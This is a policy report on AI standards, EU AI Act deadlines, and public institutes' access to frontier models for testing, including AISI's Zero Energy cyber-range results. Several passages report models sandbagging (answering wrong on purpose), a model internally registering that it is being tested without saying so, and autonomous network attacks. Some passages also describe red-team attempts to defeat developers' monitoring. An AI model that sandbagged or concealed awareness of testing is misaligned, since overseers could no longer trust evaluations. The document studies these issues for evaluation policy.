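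Partly because of these delays, the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028.

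The Commission had wanted the obligations to start only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. The Parliament and the Council both rejected this in favour of fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an analysis by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. The rules will therefore apply from 2 December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. In late October 2026, that left a little over 13 months for JTC 21 to finish its drafts, for the Commission to review them and for companies to put them into practice.

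The rules are more lenient for older systems. If a company starts selling a CV-screening tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The exemption may not last long for AI products that change often.

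Trains, aircraft and cars, which matter most to many of SystemX's partners, come under a separate part of the Act. Most of the high-risk requirements do not apply to them directly, so the EU has to introduce those requirements through each sector's rules. The Omnibus also moved machinery into this group. Until the Commission adopts the new machinery rules, due by August 2028, or matching standards appear, machine makers can rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act. The railway camera therefore needs railway rules that refer to AI, even if JTC 21 finishes everything on its list.

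### Who does the checking

Most stand-alone high-risk systems will not need an outside certificate. Under Article 43 of the Act, the maker of the CV-screening tool carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks the tool against the requirements, writes up the evidence and declares that the tool conforms. Regulators may ask for the evidence later.

The maker of a biometric identification system can do the same only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or an official substitute. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. Late standards therefore create more work for notified bodies, and member states have also been slow to set up the notified-body system. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites both delays as reasons for the heavy compliance burden.

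The assessment of AI in a medical device is normally part of the assessment that the device already needs. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and product law, so that a manufacturer can follow one set. This should save companies work, but it gives the standards bodies more to do when they are already late.

The Omnibus also makes the AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act for the Commission, the sole supervisor of most systems built on a general-purpose model by that model's developer. For example, the AI Office would supervise a hiring tool that a frontier lab sold based on its own model, while a national authority would generally supervise a start-up's tool based on the same model.

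Public institutes take part in this process at several stages. SystemX contributes mainly early on, when its engineers bring methods from industrial projects such as Confiance.ai to the committees. LNE contributes to standards too, but also evaluates and certifies. In 2021 it introduced a certificate for the processes that companies use to design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI. Such a certificate covers how a company works, so a buyer still needs test results for the particular system.

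LNE's *AI* (2024) announced an agreement with Inria to develop evaluation methods, provide test infrastructure for systems covered by the AI Act, and run regular international campaigns to "certify the performance" of general-purpose models on set tasks. Such a certificate could be reliable for those tasks as long as the test questions stayed private and the developer did not change the model, but it would not show that the model was safe for other uses.

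The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities are useful just before certification. The EU and its member states have jointly funded these networks of laboratories and realistic test sites since 2023, in manufacturing, health care, farming and food, and smart cities. A small company that makes a weeding robot, for example, could try it in fields with different soils and crops that it would struggle to arrange for itself. Under the recitals of the AI Act, the facilities are also expected to give technical support to companies and notified bodies. The company gets test results for its technical file, but it or a notified body still has to judge whether they are sufficient to show that the product complies.

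Companies pay for many of the experts on standards committees, which gives them influence over the rules for their own products. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, followed questions about JTC 21's mix of experts and the transparency rules that apply to CEN and CENELEC. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Experts from LNE or Inria can partly offset the companies' influence, but SystemX is a less clear case because its partners are manufacturers.

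### Voluntary rules for general-purpose models

European Parliament Research reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. Their developers have a voluntary code of practice on how to meet their obligations under the Act. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity. The obligations themselves are legally binding, and the AI Office can demand access to a model to check compliance.

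American guidance has less legal backing. NIST's risk management framework and its guidelines on evaluating language models are voluntary. In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the commitment as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Londono welcomes much of it but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

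AISI is working on best practice for developers, which could later inform formal standards. Its paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during a model's development. The paper follows the prime minister's September commitment to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. AISI wants to develop the practices with developers and says it does not seek to impose requirements on them.

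This is a sensible way to begin, because developers know things about training and running frontier models that committees in Brussels or London could not find out alone. But it also lets a developer ignore any practice that costs too much or delays a release. European product standards for high-risk AI are backed by law, even when the standards are late, whereas AISI can only persuade developers to follow its best practice unless a government or customer later requires it.

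### What the international network agreed

Public institutes have made more progress on how to evaluate models than on what results to require. In February 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science set out open questions about evaluation. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network had finished its first best-practice guidance, intended for third-party evaluators, by its July meeting in Seoul.

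The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a guide to benchmark evaluations. It advises evaluators to decide what they want to learn before picking a benchmark, and to keep their settings and scoring comparable with other evaluations. It also covers logging, debugging and capability elicitation (working to get the best performance out of a model). Limits on messages and attempts affect pass rates, so readers can compare two institutes' results only if both publish their settings.

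Three members also published papers on questions that the network had left open:

- Singapore's institute asked how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and setting, and not only the model inside it.
- Canada's asked what evaluators should publish. It argued for as much openness as possible, while withholding details that would help attackers or leak test questions into training data.
- INESIA asked what to do first when time, compute, access and expertise are limited.

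INESIA recommends establishing which decision an evaluation should inform, and which results would change that decision, before spending anything. These questions are the most pressing ones for small institutes. An evaluator should then start with cheap tests and run more thorough ones only if those find a problem. For example, if a ministry would ban a chatbot from its offices after any leak of confidential text, an evaluator who finds a leak in the first hour can stop. Finding no leak in the first hour is harder to interpret, because a cheap test could easily miss a serious problem.

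The network planned to turn to AI agents next. Its guidance makes results easier to compare, but it only advises evaluators. It sets no pass mark for models, so someone else would have to decide how much hacking ability is too much.

### Slow standards and fast models

The objection that standards are too slow for AI is largely right. An average European standard takes six years to develop, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the Commission wants to reduce this to four. EN 18286 was faster, taking just over three years from the Commission's request, which came when GPT-4 was two months old. A standard that fixed a list of hacking tests or a pass mark for that generation of models would have been useless before anyone could cite it.

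Critics can also object that the standard JTC 21 finished first is a management standard, so complying with it shows little about how any model behaves. Suppose two companies sell CV-screening tools. One allows a gap of at most 2 percentage points between the rejection rates of suitable men and suitable women, and the other allows 10. Both could have clear responsibilities, regular tests and complete records, and so satisfy an auditor who looks only at management. The figures would be more useful to an applicant than the audit result. The drafts on bias, datasets and accuracy are supposed to cover more of this, so their delay is more serious than the number of unfinished documents suggests.

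A management standard does have some value for models that change quickly. If it requires a company to retest after each significant change and keep the results, an investigator can find out which version was in use when something went wrong, which no benchmark can show. Procedures also last longer than tests. For example, the calculation used to set the number of test cases for the railway detector will also apply to the next detector.

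Standards can fix the procedure and leave the test itself to a document that experts update more often. A standard might require testers to use questions the developer has not seen, try several ways of eliciting the capability, report the error and repeat the test after any change to the model. A public institute could then keep the list of approved tests and replace questions once they leak. LNE, AISI and NIST already have much of the necessary experience, and shared software such as Inspect would help different testers follow the same procedure.

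This seems to me the best answer to the problem of speed, but EU law makes it awkward.

The Commission reviews the specific text of a standard before citing it. If an institute can change the tests afterwards, companies get a legal presumption based partly on material that the Commission has not reviewed. Requiring the Commission to approve every change would avoid this but make updates much slower. The Commission's October 2026 proposal would help a little by allowing wider use of outside technical specifications and interim results under certain conditions. It would also clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", its own substitute for a missing standard. The Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal.

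Updating the tests also leaves open what the pass mark should be. For a railway detector, engineers can start from accident rates that the railway already accepts. For a model that might help somebody attack a power grid, no such figure exists, and choosing one is a political decision. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, starting with the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, wants the government to decide which risks are acceptable and to answer to Parliament for those decisions.

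### A British market for assurance

The MPs also list a lack of independent verification of safety claims. Brundage (2026) describes the same problem internationally, arguing that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. One possible remedy is a market of private firms that check AI systems for a fee, with a public institute setting the terms.

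Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, propose that AISI should anchor such a market in Britain. They think AISI, whose main work depends on the goodwill of frontier labs, should have more to offer than tests of unreleased models. Under their plan, AISI would maintain Inspect as common infrastructure, which would lower costs for new firms. It would also help define the government's requirements for firms that assess AI for uses such as critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) would then certify the firms that met the requirements, which would give public bodies a list of suppliers and give private customers a mark of quality.

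The plan is attractive because independent evaluators already use Inspect, and a government that buys AI for hospitals or power stations needs competent people to test it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri openly acknowledge that AISI is a security research body, so ministers would have to widen its mandate deliberately, and that its technical staff could easily have too much to do.

Demand is less certain than they suggest. They cite a projection of up to $276 billion for the global assurance market by 2030, and a government estimate that Britain's share could reach nearly £20 billion a year, up from a little over £1 billion now. *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act* (Byrne, Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues, 2025) puts the global market for AI governance and risk management at about $2.1 billion in 2023. The definitions clearly differ, and figures this far apart are a poor basis for planning. Byrne and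 colleagues also consider regulation the most important driver of trustworthy AI in Europe. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so demand there would depend much more on government purchasing and on companies that choose to pay for checks.

UKAS normally accredits the organisations that test and certify, checking their competence against a published standard. A standard already exists for firms that certify AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025), but international standards on testing AI and on designing certification schemes for it were still in development in July 2026. If UKAS started accrediting AI assurance firms now, it would find it easiest to accredit those that audit management, and customers might take the resulting certificates as evidence about how a model behaves.

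AISI could avoid this by starting with a narrow product, such as an assistant that helps engineers at a water company find maintenance instructions. It could define the required tests, error rates and reporting, then have several firms test the same assistant. It would compare their results before UKAS accredited any of them. Wide disagreement would mean the method was not ready. If the results agreed, the water company would get useful evidence about its assistant, and AISI would not have to do every test itself.

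The same firms would find it much harder to assess the frontier model underneath. UKAS accreditation would not oblige a developer to show them anything, and they would have less bargaining power than AISI. A domestic market could therefore take over much of the product testing, where black-box access is often enough, but it could not replace AISI's work on unreleased models.

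## Access to unreleased and closed models

Even with good software and a good standard, an institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer supplies it. The developer also decides how much the tester sees. The terms black-box and white-box are too coarse to describe the options. Two testers who can only send prompts both have black-box access, but one may be using the public product with its safeguards while the other has a version that answers nearly everything.

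### Degrees of access

| Access | What the tester gets | Claims the tester can make |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product that any customer can use | What ordinary users can get from the product; that a particular safeguard fails |
| Interface with safeguards removed | Answers without the developer's filters and with fewer refusals | That the model has a capability, even if the public product blocks it |
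| Reasoning traces | The text a model writes before it answers | How the model reached an answer, as far as it wrote this down |
| Fine-tuning | Permission to train the model further | Whether refusals and gaps in knowledge survive more training |
| Activations | The model's intermediate numbers | Whether the model registers something that it leaves out of its text |
| Weights | The trained parameters | Most of the above, on a fixed copy that the tester can recheck later |
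| Internal records | Training logs, incident reports, monitoring results, interviews with staff | How the developer trained, protects and uses the model |

Developers can grant these forms of access in different combinations. A developer can show a tester its internal records without sharing the weights, and a tester who has the weights may know nothing about the training data.

The public interface is the right place to test a product, but refusals make it a poor place to look for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests where users seek prohibited help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra refused an institute's own hacking exercises at that rate, it would attempt about four out of 50, and the pass rate would mostly measure refusals. OpenAI also has Astra refuse more requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.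 An institute that sends hundreds of questions about hacking looks a lot like such an account, so its testing could lead to even more refusals.

A developer can remove safeguards that get in the way of testing. Developers usually train a model to refuse some requests and add separate programs, called classifiers, that block some requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If Fable gives no useful answer to a question about a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard stopped it. Asking Mythos the same question may show which.

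A model's capabilities without safeguards matter even if the public never gets that version, because someone may find a way around the safeguards, or steal the model and run it without the classifiers. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, has said that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models, as Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

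Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. It can help testers find out whether a model that refuses a question, or deliberately gets it wrong, is able to answer it. *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's list of its publications, describes an October 2026 study of whether filtering dangerous material out of the training data makes open-weight protein models safer. The study found the filtering effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning, a possible weakness that testing with prompts alone would not have revealed.

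Access to activations would let an outsider check findings like Anthropic's discovery that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes internally represented that it was being tested without its output mentioning this. The developer can run the tester's code on its own machines and return the results, without handing over the model.

An institute that has a model's weights can run the model on its own computers, keep its private test questions from the developer and repeat a test on exactly the same model a year later. But the weights don't include the classifiers around the public product, so the institute can't use them to test how well those classifiers protect it. The institute also has to protect the weights from hostile states that would like to steal them.

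Other claims concern the developer more than the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of catastrophic risk partly on how Anthropic trains its models, monitors their use inside the company and secures their weights. Prompting a model cannot confirm these practices, so a tester has to read records, interview staff or try to defeat the protections, as AISI has done with frontier companies' internal monitoring systems.

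Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR access for ten business days to an interface that showed the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). METR ran a few tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR could not have rerun 212 benchmarks properly in that time, so the internal information was probably more useful than extra time prompting the model would have been. But METR would have had little chance of noticing a mistake in Anthropic's scores.

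### Voluntary agreements

AISI gets access to unreleased and closed models by asking for it. It had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to share access to models and test them jointly, and the two institutes published joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 at the end of the year. AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind and started a partnership with Microsoft. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models with leading companies, and its findings had led to changes before release, according to a UK Parliament figure cited by the Chinese outlet ifeng (2026).

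The American institute also relies on voluntary agreements. Its first, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, covered access to major new models before and after release.

Developers benefit from giving access because government testers may know things about attackers that a company does not. Cooperation can also give testers deeper access than a law could easily require, since a cooperative developer will switch off safeguards and lend engineers when something breaks. But the developer chooses the model version, the safeguards setting and the length of the test, and AISI cannot penalize a developer that refuses.

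### The AI Office's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission and its AI Office powers that AISI lacks over general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the Commission can request a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents do not settle whether the developer complies. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Commission can ask for access through an interface or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model.

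Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that fails to give access to a model. The maximum is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros.

On paper, Article 91 covers much of what a tester would want from internal records, and Article 92 covers much of the rest. But Article 92 doesn't mention weights, activations or fine-tuning, and a developer could dispute whether "technical means" includes them. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the AI Office probably couldn't demand access to a model that isn't yet available in Europe. AISI's agreements are strongest on access to models before release.

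The obligations on developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. It is unclear whether the AI Office has used either power in the first four months of enforcement. The Act does not require it to announce a request for information, so the lack of an announcement is little evidence either way.

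It is unclear whether INESIA, which can't sign agreements itself, has ever had an unreleased frontier model to test. One of its members, Inria, has been AISI's research partner since February 2024, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI in June 2026. AISI describes both the partnership and the statement in terms of research and collaboration, and mentions sharing access to models only when describing the American agreement.

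The same uncertainty applies to the IRTs, although they need such access less. Their published work mostly uses partners' own systems and open-weight models, and the ordinary interface is often sufficient for a product like the train manufacturer's assistant. Article 92 may eventually give European institutes a better way to get access, because the Commission could appoint experts from LNE or Inria to evaluate a model on its behalf.

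### How AISI lost access and regained it

In 2026 the American government began to influence who could use new models, and AISI's access turned out to depend on that government as well as on AISI's relations with the developers.

The first restrictions came in June, when the government barred foreign users from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department was concerned that users could get around the guardrails on Anthropic's newest models. The government lifted the ban after a few weeks, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

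In July the White House took on a more regular role. Anthropic had been choosing which organisations could use Mythos for cyber defence through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both lists of partners now need government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but people who spoke to CNBC disagreed.

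Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports the company as saying that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to include international partners "as quickly as possible". The Cabinet Office replied, accurately, that AISI was still working closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic, but did not address the institute's exclusion. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same week.

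On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later *Politico* reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report and that Anthropic appeared to have complied. Both companies declined to comment on the request.

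An American official gave two reasons. The government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and it wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The security argument is reasonable for a model that can find flaws in widely used software, provided the review is quick. It is weaker for models already on sale. British customers could use Opus 5.5 from 22 September, and AISI presumably could too, but only with the safeguards on.

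The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra fits that account only if American testers had already finished testing the model.

British ministers argued that the state needs its own technical expertise. AI minister Kanishka Narayan compared AISI with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament created the inspectorate after earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because nobody could enforce them. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) also promised to "legislate wherever necessary". *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that he called frontier AI a question of both national security and "democratic power".

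On 11 October, the day before Narayan gave that speech, *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, which *Politico* had revealed 17 days earlier. AISI could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher, citing *The Telegraph*, credits Narayan's private lobbying for the reversal. The administration gave no public reason, and neither it nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

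The gap was longer than 17 days, because AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, at least 40 days before the reversal. In the meantime, it published a study of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, more than three weeks after that model went on sale. An institute that loses access can still study older models, but it learns about the newest ones too late to influence their release.

### Zero Energy

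By November AISI again had access to an unreleased OpenAI model, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. From 10 to 13 November it tested the model on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range to date. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks and defence.

AISI's earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness for models to find. Zero Energy has none, and imitates a company network that follows many good security practices. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range tests whether a model can find a route through the network and use it without human help.

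GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a fastest time of 5 hours 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

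Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about this network. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of doing that, so the true success rate here is probably higher. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they are weak evidence of how the model would do on others. GPT-6 Astra's unfinished runs also add some uncertainty, because if there was one and AISI had counted it as a failure, the success rate would be 92% instead of 100%.

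AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect the performance of the public product, which has safeguards on. Through the public interface alone, AISI would have learned mainly how often the models refuse. That is useful, but it would have told the government very little about what an attacker could do with a stolen copy.

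Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports two other limitations: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed, the error can't fully explain GPT-6.2 Astra's result. The lack of defenders may matter more, because a network without them hardly tests a model's skill at evasion. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra always succeeded at simulated network attacks but managed only 52% on tasks that involved evasion.

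Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. AISI's results appear to contradict this, but the two testers may define "hardened" differently, and AISI's runs may have been longer. Outside researchers cannot resolve the discrepancy without seeing both sets of targets.

The result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. Zero Energy is much closer to the second criterion. It provides no direct evidence about many real systems, because it is one simulated network.

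The timing also had drawbacks. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each would take over a week if done one after another, so AISI must have run several at once to finish in four days. A four-day window leaves little time to find a setup error, fix it and start again. AISI published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model.

### Legal rights and goodwill

The autumn's events are a good argument for a legal right to test. AISI lost its access through no fault of its own and could not appeal. If an institute has a statutory right, the developer needs a legal reason to refuse, and the institute can plan its staff and equipment around tests it knows will happen.

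A law also treats developers alike. AISI's named partners are large American companies and London-based Google DeepMind, which has an American owner. The AI Act applies to any developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, whether American, Chinese or French. This matters for the evidence as well as for fairness, because if developers with poor safeguards are less likely to volunteer, the models AISI tests will look safer on average than the models people use.

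Security may be the most serious disadvantage of compelling developers to give access. Each additional institute that can use a frontier model without safeguards creates another opportunity for theft or misuse. If 27 EU countries each had a right to the weights, the risk of theft would depend mostly on the weakest of their 27 security teams. The AI Office's central role reduces this risk, and access on the developer's own computers would be safer still for most tests.

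A legal demand is also slower and less flexible. The Commission has to state its purpose and legal basis and set a deadline, and a reluctant developer can provide only what the request specifies. AISI needed a working pre-release model with its safeguards off for four days in November, and that kind of access is hard to write into a statute in advance.

Finally, a developer can avoid the obligation by releasing its model later in that country, or not at all. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations for other reasons, but the restriction shows that staggered releases are practical. A threat to do this is more credible against Britain than against the much larger EU market. If a developer did withhold a model from Britain, British companies would go without its help in defending their networks, while attackers abroad might still be able to use it against them.

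Britain has not decided whether to legislate. In a September letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the parliamentary committee on business and science, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was still considering the full range of interventions. The changes he planned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October concerned reports of AI-related breaches by operators of critical infrastructure, not access to models.

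A fairly modest law could require any developer that sells a frontier model in Britain to give AISI the same access it gives another government's testers, by the time the model goes on sale. This could keep most of the benefits of the present system, since voluntary agreements would still provide earlier and deeper access, and developers would find it harder to treat Britain worse than the United States. But the law would not override an order from the US government. A developer that faced both would probably obey the US order and keep the model out of Britain, leaving AISI with neither a pre-release copy nor the public version to test.

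## Compute, budgets and staff

An institute that has access to a model still needs computers and people who know how to test it. Frontier labs spend billions of dollars on both, but mostly to build models and serve customers. Testing a model costs far less, so a public institute doesn't need a lab's budget to do it, although the cost is rising.

### Training, testing and hosting

Training a frontier model is by far the largest cost. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and is trained on 30 trillion tokens would therefore need 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If each accelerator (a specialised chip) sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run takes 12.5 million accelerator-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, that is about $38 million, excluding staff,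 data and earlier experiments.

Assurance work rarely needs any of this. Researchers who study how training data affects safety do have to train models, but they can usually start with small ones.

An institute needs hardly any hardware of its own to test a closed model. The model runs on the developer's machines, the institute pays by the token, and its own computers only have to run the sandboxes.

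Hosting a model is more demanding. An institute has to host the model, or get the developer to host it, to inspect activations or keep a fixed copy to retest later. A model with one trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up about one terabyte, so the weights alone need at least 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Stored at 16 bits, they would need 25. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, which reduces computation but not the memory needed, because the next token may need different parameters.

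The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Servers often hold eight accelerators, so in practice the institute would use two servers, with 280 gigabytes to spare. Long agent runs, or many short ones at once, can fill that quickly. At $3 an hour each, the 16 accelerators would cost about $35,000 a month if they ran day and night.

Some kinds of inspection multiply these figures. Suppose the model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 numbers per token, at 2 bytes a number. Saving all these numbers for a million tokens takes 2 terabytes, twice the size of the model, so researchers usually save only a few layers. Fine-tuning every parameter by the standard method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 200 accelerators for this model. Training only a small set of added parameters takes far fewer accelerators.

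### What one evaluation costs

For a model behind a developer's interface, the arithmetic is simple:

cost = tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses results from five attempts at each of the 71 capture-the-flag exercises in an AISI set, with a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt reached the cap, the total would be 17.75 billion tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) puts the average run under this cap at about $10 and the most expensive at less than $60. A run that used all 50 million tokens therefore cost less than $1.20 per million. Five attempts at every exercise would cost about $3,550 for one model at the average cost per run, and at most $21,300 if every attempt reached the cap.

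An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, but Anthropic charged less for text that the model had recently processed. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate for such text was 50 cents per million tokens, compared with list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A run of 50 million tokens, including half a million of output, would cost about $49 if 47 million of the tokens were repeats, and $260 without the discount.

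The main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues was much bigger. It tested six models on five other benchmarks under two sets of rules, and could have used up to 329 billion tokens, or about $395,000 at the same rate. The actual cost was probably well below that because many attempts stopped early. Software such as optstop can cut the number of runs further.

### Why a low cap understates capability

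Evaluators cap an agent's tokens or steps to keep tests affordable and comparable. These caps used to do little harm, because older models soon got stuck and made no progress with extra tokens. Newer models recover from mistakes and keep going.

AISI and the security company Irregular tested the effect of larger budgets on their own private hacking tasks, using models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. Both newer and older models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones improved more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as beyond the models' ability. AISI acknowledges that the samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to give precise success rates.

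The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that passes 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of roughly 4.6 doublings. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. A government that had decided to act at 20% and tested only at 2 million tokens would have concluded that it had plenty of time.

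*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also found that performance kept rising with the budget, without levelling off. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, one requiring a 32-step attack on a company and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

Hacking is a favourable case for extra computing. McFadyen and colleagues compared typical published caps with much higher ones on five other benchmarks.

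| Benchmark | Typical cap (tokens) | Higher cap | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
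| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the team used only 12 problems, so each is worth 8.3 points, and the gain varied a lot between models. The two programming benchmarks gained little because their usual caps were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a rise of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This is consistent with the table because that comparison starts from a much lower cap. HealthBench scores, by contrast, had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

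The scoring rule also affects the results. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and on most of the benchmarks the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. This is reasonable for hacking, since an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but someone who asks an expert question may have no way to tell which answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each one was correct, and 9.3 when it did not. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

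A low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run of each task with the time a skilled person would need, using 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

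The headline figures depend a good deal on how many tokens a model can use. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, it was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI also found that, for the best models released over the past year, the upward trend in this length was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

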